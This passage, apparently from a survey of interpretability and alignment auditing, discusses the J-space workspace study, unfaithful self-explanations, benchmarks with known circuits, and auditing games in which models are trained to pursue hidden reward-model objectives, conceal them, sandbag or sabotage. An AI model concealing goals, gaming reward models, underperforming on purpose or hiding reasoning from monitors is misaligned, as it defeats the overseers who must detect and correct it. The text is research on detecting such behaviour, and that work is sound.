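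Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish. It evidently used one source of information about the language to write and another to report what the language was. This is the best reason in the study to distrust self-reports as a guide to everything a model is doing.

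The lens also produced words relevant to safety. When Claude read fabricated search results, these included "fake" and "fraud", even when its answer didn't describe the results as fake. During some safety evaluations, the lens produced "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour. As with the natural language autoencoders, such words don't show that the model believed it was being tested.

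### Is it a global workspace?

The name comes from a theory in neuroscience. In this theory, many specialised processes work in the brain without our awareness, and a few of their results enter a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes them available for speech, planning and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude, but not that Claude has the brain's architecture. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token, whereas the theory relies on loops of activity between brain regions.

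The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes, so their effect on its reports is to be expected. The swaps in silent reasoning are more surprising. So is the finding that the Spanish text continued undisturbed, because directions that had a large effect on everything would have changed that text too.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study by Gurnee and colleagues, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped to develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the commentators differ on how much the study has shown. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, but note that the study had not fully established "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace. Later analyses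 found an abrupt choice between two readings of ambiguous evidence, which is a step toward establishing ignition.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI could be conscious, agree that Claude has some representations available for both report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single system, or workspace. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, through largely unrelated mechanisms. The lens used to find them would still group them together, because it selects whatever influences later words. It also works with single tokens, so it could miss a concept that takes several tokens to write, or count "dog" and "Dog" as two concepts. This makes it hard to measure how much the supposed workspace can hold.

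Outsiders can check some of the findings. Neel Nanda's contribution to the commentary includes an independent replication of some of them on an open model, but the experiments on Claude itself still depend on Anthropic.

### Does written reasoning show how a model got its answer?

Users often ask models to explain their answers. In a 2025 experiment that Dehaene and Naccache cite, Anthropic's researchers compared a model's explanation of an addition with the computation inside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method and it gives the correct answer, but it isn't what the researchers found the model doing.

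The model had learned to add from one kind of training signal and to explain addition from another, and nothing forced the two to match. Reasoning written before an answer is better evidence of how the model reached it, because the model reads that reasoning while producing everything that follows. Researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the answer by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Even if it does, the text may leave out other steps. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, although the model wrote only the answer. So when a monitor finds no sign of a step in the written reasoning, the model may still have computed it.

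### What follows about experience

Philosophers often follow Ned Block in distinguishing access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A state is access conscious if its information is available for reasoning, action and report, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The J-space experiments provide direct evidence about access consciousness. Whether they also provide evidence about phenomenal consciousness depends on how the two are related, which swapping vectors cannot settle.

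Dehaene and Naccache think the supposed extra question about experience will disappear once scientists explain access in enough detail. They still expect Claude's case to be very different from ours, since it has no body and keeps no lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin and colleagues call the study the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research, but remain highly uncertain about experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and Lindsey doesn't try to address the question. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, says the result doesn't demonstrate subjective experience or its absence.

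The causal criterion can't help much with reports of distress. Lindsey could test a model's reports about "bread" because he knew when he had planted that concept. To test a report of distress the same way, a researcher would have to produce or remove the distress itself and know they had done so, and nobody knows how to do that in a machine. They could plant the concept of distress, but a model that then reported feeling distressed might only be describing the concept. Denials are no better as evidence, because a developer can get either answer by choosing the training examples. Macar and colleagues trained several models to affirm that they have thoughts and internal states instead of denying it.

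## Testing methods on systems whose workings are known

Lindsey could tell whether Claude had named an injected thought correctly because he had chosen the thought himself. Similarly, if researchers can't check a method's interpretation of an ordinary model, they can test the method on a system they already understand and see whether it gives the right answer.

### A microprocessor in place of a brain

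Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor from the era of the Apple I and the Atari games console. Engineers know how this chip works at every level. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch these parts on and off. Another team had photographed the chip and built an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could record the activity of any transistor or disable it. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

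The researchers first broke the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of 200 stopped two, any one of 186 stopped only one, and any one of the other 1,565 stopped none. The chip's transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, and different games depend on different ones as they start up. None is specialised for a particular game, such as Donkey Kong. But a neuroscientist who found a brain cell that only one behaviour depended on might conclude that the cell was specialised for that behaviour.

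Their other methods also gave a mixture of true and misleading results.

| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store the chip's state, invert signals or control registers | How the groups work together to compute anything |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with screen brightness | Strong correlations for a few transistors | The transistors shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
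| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

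The last method, which looks the most successful, depended on already knowing how the chip works. Jonas and Kording compared the six components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and showed the clearest matches. They also chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. Someone without the chip's design would not have had the 25 signals, and might have given the components quite different names.

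Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and that their experiments were crude in some ways. If they had made the chip repeat a single operation, breaking transistors might have taught them more. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Researchers studying neural networks can run much more controlled experiments, but they often don't know what to search for either.

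### Networks with a known circuit

A processor is very different from a trained network, so researchers have also built transformers with known circuits. One tool, Tracr, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out, so whoever wrote the program knows which components do what. But most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, and features don't share neurons through superposition. A method could do well on them and still fail on trained networks, which are much messier.

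Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) therefore trained new networks to contain the same circuits. They assigned each step of a program to one component of the network. During training, they replaced a component's output on one input with its output on another, and penalised the network if its final output differed from what the program would give after the same change to the matching step.

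This penalty alone doesn't stop the network from using components outside the intended circuit. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 using only component A, which holds 3x. Components B and C hold x and −x, and the network adds all three and then adds 2. For x = 1 it gives the correct output, 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5. If we patch in A from a run with x = 5, it gives 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, which matches the program, so the network passes the test. But patching in B from the same run instead changes the output from 5 to 9, so A is not the whole circuit.

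Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a second penalty. Let y be the correct output for an input b, and let M(b, V ← s) be the network's output on b when component V takes its value from input s. For every V outside the circuit, training also minimises

Σ Loss(y, M(b, V ← s)),

so that patching V leaves the answer unchanged. The collection contains 86 networks, including one with a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. The researchers tested circuit-finding methods on 16 of the others.

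Gupta and colleagues scored five methods by how well each separated connections inside a network's known circuit from those outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). If we picked one score at random from each of these two methods, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which used circuits that people had found by hand, found no significant difference between them. Edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, did poorly, but a refined version did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the refined version is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on only 16 networks could easily miss a real difference.

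The ranking may also depend on how they built the networks. They found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained each one until all the patches worked perfectly. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them, but gradient-based attribution was among the best approaches on the ordinary models in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find these small circuits won't give faithful results on large language models. The small gradients are a reason to doubt this, since a method could fail on these networks because of a peculiarity that large models don't share.

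Even the "known" circuits are not completely certain. When the researchers replaced components with their average values, only those inside the circuit affected the output, but when they set components to zero (zero ablation), some outside it did too. They acknowledge this uncertainty, although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

### A model with a hidden objective

Auditors want to know whether a model has a motive it doesn't reveal, a question far removed from circuits for small tasks. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced the best-known example.

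Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose objective is to get high scores from its reward model, the program that rates a model's answers during training. It was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in the reward model, rather than only list the habits.

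*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. It contrasts this with a later game about sandbagging, in which models deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the sandbaggers.

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a person who has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start over as often as researchers like. An agent with interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Much of the gain could come from more attempts, since four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. Anthropic also used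 this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a model that wasn't used in its development.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped these agents win only if it had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the SAE may have worked as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would be little use to an auditor if the model had developed a bad motive that no document described.

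They therefore trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on ordinary data only and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that did not know about the game. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, while agents without one found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read NLA text describing it as a case of "known reward model biases".

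The full paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this comparison but also gives reasons to be careful:

- They placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know where to look.
- The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had noticed to its cause.
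- When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

As with Claude's apparent suspicion of tests, the idea could have come from the verbaliser. The verbaliser started with everything the audited model had learned from the invented documents, so it could have recognised chocolate in a recipe and supplied the explanation from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out this hidden knowledge. That is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that the activation at a particular word represented reward-model bias. Researchers could run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If the NLA's explanations still mentioned reward models, the idea would be coming from the verbaliser.

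Outsiders can't rerun the experiment on Anthropic's model, but Anthropic has released an open-source replica of the model from the original game.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool that helps with one hidden motive may not help with another, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one version secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models in total.

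An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate over all models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2 |
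| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

None of the three best tools reads activations. Tools that do, such as SAEs and activation oracles, helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. For these models, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% with these tools. For models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

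Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. This is a good example of suggestion, because the intervention itself produced confessions, whether or not the models had the faults.

In other cases a tool gave a useful clue but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handled the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. A low success rate can therefore result from a weak agent as well as an uninformative tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so a better agent might change the ranking.

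### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training of the kind used to plant behaviours changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, and they suggest that behaviours with more varied origins may leave less obvious traces. In their results, average success across the tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same, and nobody knows which kind a future model will resemble.

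I think a more worrying difference is that Marks and colleagues' model has a single hidden motive, which researchers wrote down before training it, while a model that comes out of ordinary training may have dozens of odd habits with no common cause. An auditor who always looked for one underlying motive would do well in the game but might invent a motive for the ordinary model. Researchers could test for this by including some models with unrelated habits and no shared motive, and deducting points from auditors who claim to find one.

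Defenders can reply that planted behaviours are harder to find in at least one way, because researchers train the models to hide them, while accidental flaws may not be hidden. Auditing methods have also found flaws that nobody planted, such as the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers. Anthropic reports that one of its 2025 agents, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, also detected a tendency in Claude 4 that the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

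These successes show that the methods can find accidental flaws as well as planted ones. Their success rate on accidental flaws is unknown, because nobody knows how many they missed. Planted behaviours are still a good way to compare tools, and a tool that fails on many kinds of them needs other evidence in its favour before anyone relies on it.

### From a hit rate to a probability

Suppose planted behaviours were perfectly representative and a method found 70% of them. If an auditor tests a new model for hidden objectives and the method gives a positive result, the probability that the result is correct is not simply 70%, because it also depends on how often the method gives a positive result when there is no hidden objective (the false-positive rate) and how common hidden objectives are among the models tested (the base rate).

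Let h be the hit rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a reported objective is real is

P = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)].

In this example, whose numbers are invented, 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, so b is 1%. A method with a 70% hit rate correctly flags 7 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 models without one. Only 7 of the roughly 57 flags are correct, or 12%. The table shows how this percentage changes while the hit rate stays at 70%.

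| Base rate | False-positive rate | True reports per 1,000 models | False reports per 1,000 models | Probability that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 7 | 49.5 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 7 | 5 | 59% |
| 20% | 5% | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| 50% | 5% | 350 | 25 | 93% |

Grünbaum's ratio is the same in the first, third and fourth rows, since a report is 14 times as likely if the objective exists as if it doesn't (70/5). The evidence is equally strong in all three rows, but the starting odds differ.

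Auditing games seldom measure the false-positive rate. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so its success rates can't show what an agent would report about a model without one. The success rates also hide false claims, because an agent gets ten guesses per run. If the ten guesses were all different and no more than one was right, even the best tool's 58% success rate would mean that fewer than 6% of guesses were correct. The true figure may be higher, because some guesses may repeat each other or describe real quirks that Llama already had.

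In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions with no planted flaw. A human auditor with an automated assistant had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model, so he classified all five correctly. Working alone, the automated assistant identified only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of them.

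This is a good result for human review, although the saboteurs had no training in concealment and the audit relied on behaviour, not activations. But with only two harmless models, it provides very little evidence about false positives. An auditor who wrongly accused 78% of harmless models would still clear both about 5% of the time. If the false positive rate were 78% and 1% of models were saboteurs, an accusation would raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to only about 1.3%, even if the auditor caught every saboteur. To show with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 harmless models without a false accusation.

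Testing that many models would be expensive, and it still wouldn't reveal the base rate. An auditor can better check a particular report by looking for a second kind of evidence, such as training data that would explain the objective. In the first row of the table, a report had a 12% chance of being true. If a second test had the same 70% hit rate and 5% false-positive rate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, a positive result would raise that chance to 66%.

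## Rival explanations of the same network and proposed rules of evidence

A second test can make an auditor more confident that a finding is real but still leave its interpretation open. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The translation needs a gender for the doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". Suppose every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no sentence like those in training would show which. If it stands for "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, whereas a neuron for "male" would only express a gender the model had determined in some other way. An auditor would have to test sentences about a female doctor or a male teacher to find out which it is.

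### Underdetermination and identifiability

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. In 1850, Léon Foucault had found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, while the theory that light consists of particles predicted the opposite. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so a defender of the theory could keep it and change one of those assumptions. In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that we can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if we change enough of our other beliefs.

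If a neuron labelled "deception" does not activate while a model lies, interpretability researchers can drop the label or keep it by supposing that other neurons took over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

The doctor neuron is a simpler case, because both explanations fit the data without extra assumptions. More data would decide between them. Some rival explanations can't be separated by any data. For example, the two standard formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict exactly the same motions.

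Statisticians study a related problem called identifiability. A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together single out one set of values for its parameters. We can't identify two numbers if we know only that they add up to 10, but if we also know that the first is larger by 4, they must be 7 and 3. The factors in mental tests could be rotated because they weren't identifiable, and Thurstone's simple structure was the extra assumption meant to fix this.

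### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual interpretability tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could test every possible explanation. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

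They searched in two ways. In one, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still answered every question correctly. For each unit in these circuits, they then listed the logical operations its activation could stand for, given their interpretation of the units that feed it. This gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

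The other search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could represent their intermediate steps. A match counted only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. The search found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

An invented network with four hidden units shows how this can happen:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), h₃ = ReLU(A − B), h₄ = ReLU(B − A)

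output = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

The network answers "true" if the output is above 0.5.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers are still right if we keep only h₁ and h₂, which compute "at least one, but not both", or only h₃ and h₄, which compute "A without B, or B without A". A single unit can also have two readings. If all four units count as the circuit, we can count h₁ as "on" when its value is at least 1, so that it stands for "at least one", or only when its value is 2, so that it stands for "both". Either reading is consistent, because h₃ and h₄ already determine the answer.

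The number of competing explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

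These counts exaggerate the disagreement. If a circuit works, the same circuit with one idle connection added also works, and the search counts both. The test for circuits was also lenient, since it required only correct answers. Both of the small circuits in the invented example would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same units from the circuit and from the whole network. Removing h₁ and h₂ leaves nothing of the circuit made of those two units, while the whole network still gets every answer right. The network is best described as computing XOR twice, with each "rival" circuit doing one of the two computations.

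The 159 algorithm matches are harder to dismiss, because each passed every intervention. In their circuit search, Méloux and colleagues also ignored explanations that spread one logical step over several units. They accept that language models might behave differently from tiny networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale needs to show why.

### What can we still claim?

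These results undermine the claim "this is how the network does it" if the only evidence is that a circuit gives the right answers or that an algorithm passes interchange tests. They don't undermine weaker claims, such as that h₁ and h₂ are enough to compute XOR, which is true whatever the other units do. A conclusion that follows from every surviving explanation is also safe, even if nobody knows which explanation is correct.

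XOR is an unusually hard case because it has only four possible inputs. Once researchers have tested the network on all four, rival explanations can differ only about what happens inside it. Explanations of a language model usually make different predictions for some input that nobody has tried. If one account implies that a model will sabotage a task when it believes nobody is watching, and another implies that it won't, an auditor can use that difference to choose which experiment to run.

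Claims about internal states are more vulnerable to rival explanations. "The model suspects a test" and "the model recognises exam-style formatting" may predict the same behaviour on every benchmark, as "doctor" and "male" did in the translation example. An auditor can't keep the claim by asserting only what the two explanations share, because they differ on the content of the state, which is what the claim is about.

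Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference did not narrow the explanations of their networks to one, and they ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more node.

### Two ways to multiply shuffles

In one such disagreement, researchers have argued in detail about networks with a single hidden layer that learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a list. The network receives two rearrangements of five items and must output the result of doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form the group S₅, so there are only 14,400 possible pairs, and the network can learn the correct answer for all of them.

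Three cards are enough to explain the dispute. The label 231 means the shuffle that moves the card in place 1 to place 2, the card in place 2 to place 3, and the card in place 3 to place 1. We first do y = 132, which swaps the last two cards, and then x = 213, which swaps the first two. Card 1 stays put and then moves to place 2. Card 2 moves to place 3 and stays there. Card 3 moves to place 2 and then to place 1. The correct answer, written xy, is therefore 231.

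Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Imagine the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each shuffle is then a turn or a flip of the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix ρ can describe it. Doing one shuffle after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices, so ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group. The network scores each candidate answer z by

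tr[ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)],

where z⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes z, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. If z is correct, the moves cancel out and leave the triangle as it was, which gives a trace of 2. If they amount to a flip, the trace is 0, and if they amount to a third of a turn, it is −1.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network. The only sign of matrix multiplication they found was a simple part that tracks whether a shuffle consists of an odd or even number of swaps. They proposed that hidden units check where individual cards end up. For example, the shuffles that send card 1 to place 2 form a coset. We can produce all of them by taking each shuffle that leaves card 1 in place and then swapping the cards in places 1 and 2.

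In a version of their example scaled down to three cards, the unit for "card 1 ends in place 2" adds two numbers. The first is 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether x fills place 2 from place 1, 2 or 3. The second is −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether y puts card 1 in place 1, 2 or 3. The numbers cancel only if y puts card 1 in the place from which x fills place 2. In our example they are 2 and −2, so the unit stays at zero. If the sum is positive, the unit activates and pushes the network away from answers that send card 1 to place 2. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so other units with the signs reversed have to detect those cases. Nine such checks, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

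These procedures are different, but they produce almost the same scores. For each candidate answer, the table compares the trace with the number of cards that the candidate sends to the same place as 231 does.

| Candidate answer | Cards sent to the right place | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 231 (correct) | 3 | 2 |
| 132 | 1 | 0 |
| 213 | 1 | 0 |
| 321 | 1 | 0 |
| 123 | 0 | −1 |
| 312 | 0 | −1 |

The trace is always the number of matches minus 1. This also holds for five items if the matrices come from the "standard" representation, which these networks often learn. A researcher who finds that a network's output rises and falls with the trace therefore can't tell whether the network is multiplying matrices or counting matches.

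### Why both accounts looked confirmed

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence that representations matter. In one of their networks for five items, two representations accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the weights that encode the inputs. Removing the terms they identified raised the network's loss from almost 0 to 20.9, and keeping only those terms left the loss almost unchanged. But the terms for the product ρ(x)ρ(y), which the network would need to compute if it multiplied matrices, accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the hidden units.

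Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six. Most hidden units had almost exactly the same value for every shuffle in a coset. The researchers searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the best fit to each unit, which could make a loose fit look good, but for most units the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing the units that didn't fit had no effect on accuracy in 126 of the 128 five-item networks.

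They also tested the coset account's predictions by intervening on the networks. Swapping the encodings of the first and second inputs reduced accuracy from 99.99% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced it to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, because the two contributions still cancelled when they should. Another test replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a unit responded to negative sums as well as positive ones. The networks had never used this function in training, yet their average loss fell from about 2 millionths to less than 1 trillionth. The coset account predicts an improvement because every unit now detects every mismatch, but Stander and colleagues saw no reason to expect one if the network multiplies matrices.

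Their explanation accounted for most of the earlier evidence and some new results. It had also passed tests it could have failed, which should have been enough by the field's ordinary standards.

### What the third paper found

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, a different team from the one that answered Makelov, trained 100 more networks on S₅. They concluded that both accounts described individual units correctly but did not explain how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the step that involves ReLU as a black box. Under the coset account, two numbers must cancel for the right pairs of inputs, but many sets of numbers do that. If the numbers in the card example were 2, 1.99 and −2 instead of 2, 0 and −2, the unit would still give exactly zero for a match, but almost zero for some mismatches,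 so the network would make mistakes.

Their own account starts from something both teams had missed. When we shuffle the cards, the corners of the triangle only change places with one another. Let b and b′ each stand for an arrow from the centre to a corner, and let a be a fixed arrow in some direction. The network's score for answer z is then

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′],

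where the sum runs over all nine pairs of corners. Take the unit with b at corner 2 and b′ at corner 1. The first number inside ReLU depends only on which corner x moves to corner 2, and the second only on where y moves corner 1. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the card example are the positions of the three corners along a. The unit is therefore constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, and each of its two inputs is a weighted sum of the entries of one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. If the arrows to the corners have length 1, the nine units together give the correct answer a score of 4, two of the wrong answers 1 and the other three −2.

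For four items the corners form a tetrahedron, and for five they are the tips of five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. The new account also explained why, in the 2023 results, networks learned one of S₅'s two 4×4 matrix representations far more often than the other. The more common one needs only 5 arrows and so 25 units, while the other needs at least 10 arrows and so 100 units.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each to prove that a network is accurate. Their program takes the network's weights and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the idealised network's lead, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, and the most that lead could shrink in the real network, allowing for errors in the scores of both correct and wrong answers. If the lead is 5 and can't shrink by more than 3, the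 real network must be right. If it could shrink by 6, the program can't prove whether the real network is right on that question. If the explanation is false, the guarantee will be weak but still true.

Testing all 14,400 questions took an average of 2.20 seconds. The program took 0.75 seconds, because the new account's symmetry lets it check the idealised network on all the questions by checking just one. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It could guarantee nothing for about half, and many of these did not fit the account, for example because they lacked units for some pairs of arrows. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

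They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked as the coset account says, and the results went in the same direction. Although the interventions could have refuted the account, a false account could also pass them. In Grünbaum's terms, the results were positive instances that gave the coset account little support against its rivals.

This settles the dispute for about half of the networks, which is all that Wu and colleagues claim. The failure of the coset program is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had to assume the worst about everything the informal explanation left open when they turned it into a proof. Somebody who favoured the coset account might write a better program. Saving a second and a half on S₅ also has no practical value, and it is not yet known whether anyone can write such proofs for a large language model.

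### Publishing the assumptions and the failures

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with this dispute as an example of what happens without common standards. They say that the two accounts were partly correct but could not be compared because of inconsistent methods. This differs slightly from the finding by Wu and colleagues that the teams had studied the same kind of network and described real properties of its units, but that neither had gone far enough to show how those properties produced the answer.

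Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, instead of leaving them in chat servers and forum threads. Researchers would gradually turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on a network with random weights. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. This record could be the most useful part of the proposal for claims about internal states, because when somebody finds a fault in a tool, readers could see which safety findings are in doubt.

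They cite reporting rules for gene-expression experiments and a system for grading medical evidence as precedents. They report no trial of the platform, and the platform would need many people to do unrewarded work for years. They also acknowledge that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

A less demanding rule would require authors to state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) propose this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They borrow the rule from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect normally explains why the data can reveal one. They want the abstract to state whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, and a numbered section in the main text to list the assumptions. For each important assumption, authors should test it, measure how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding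 would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption were false.

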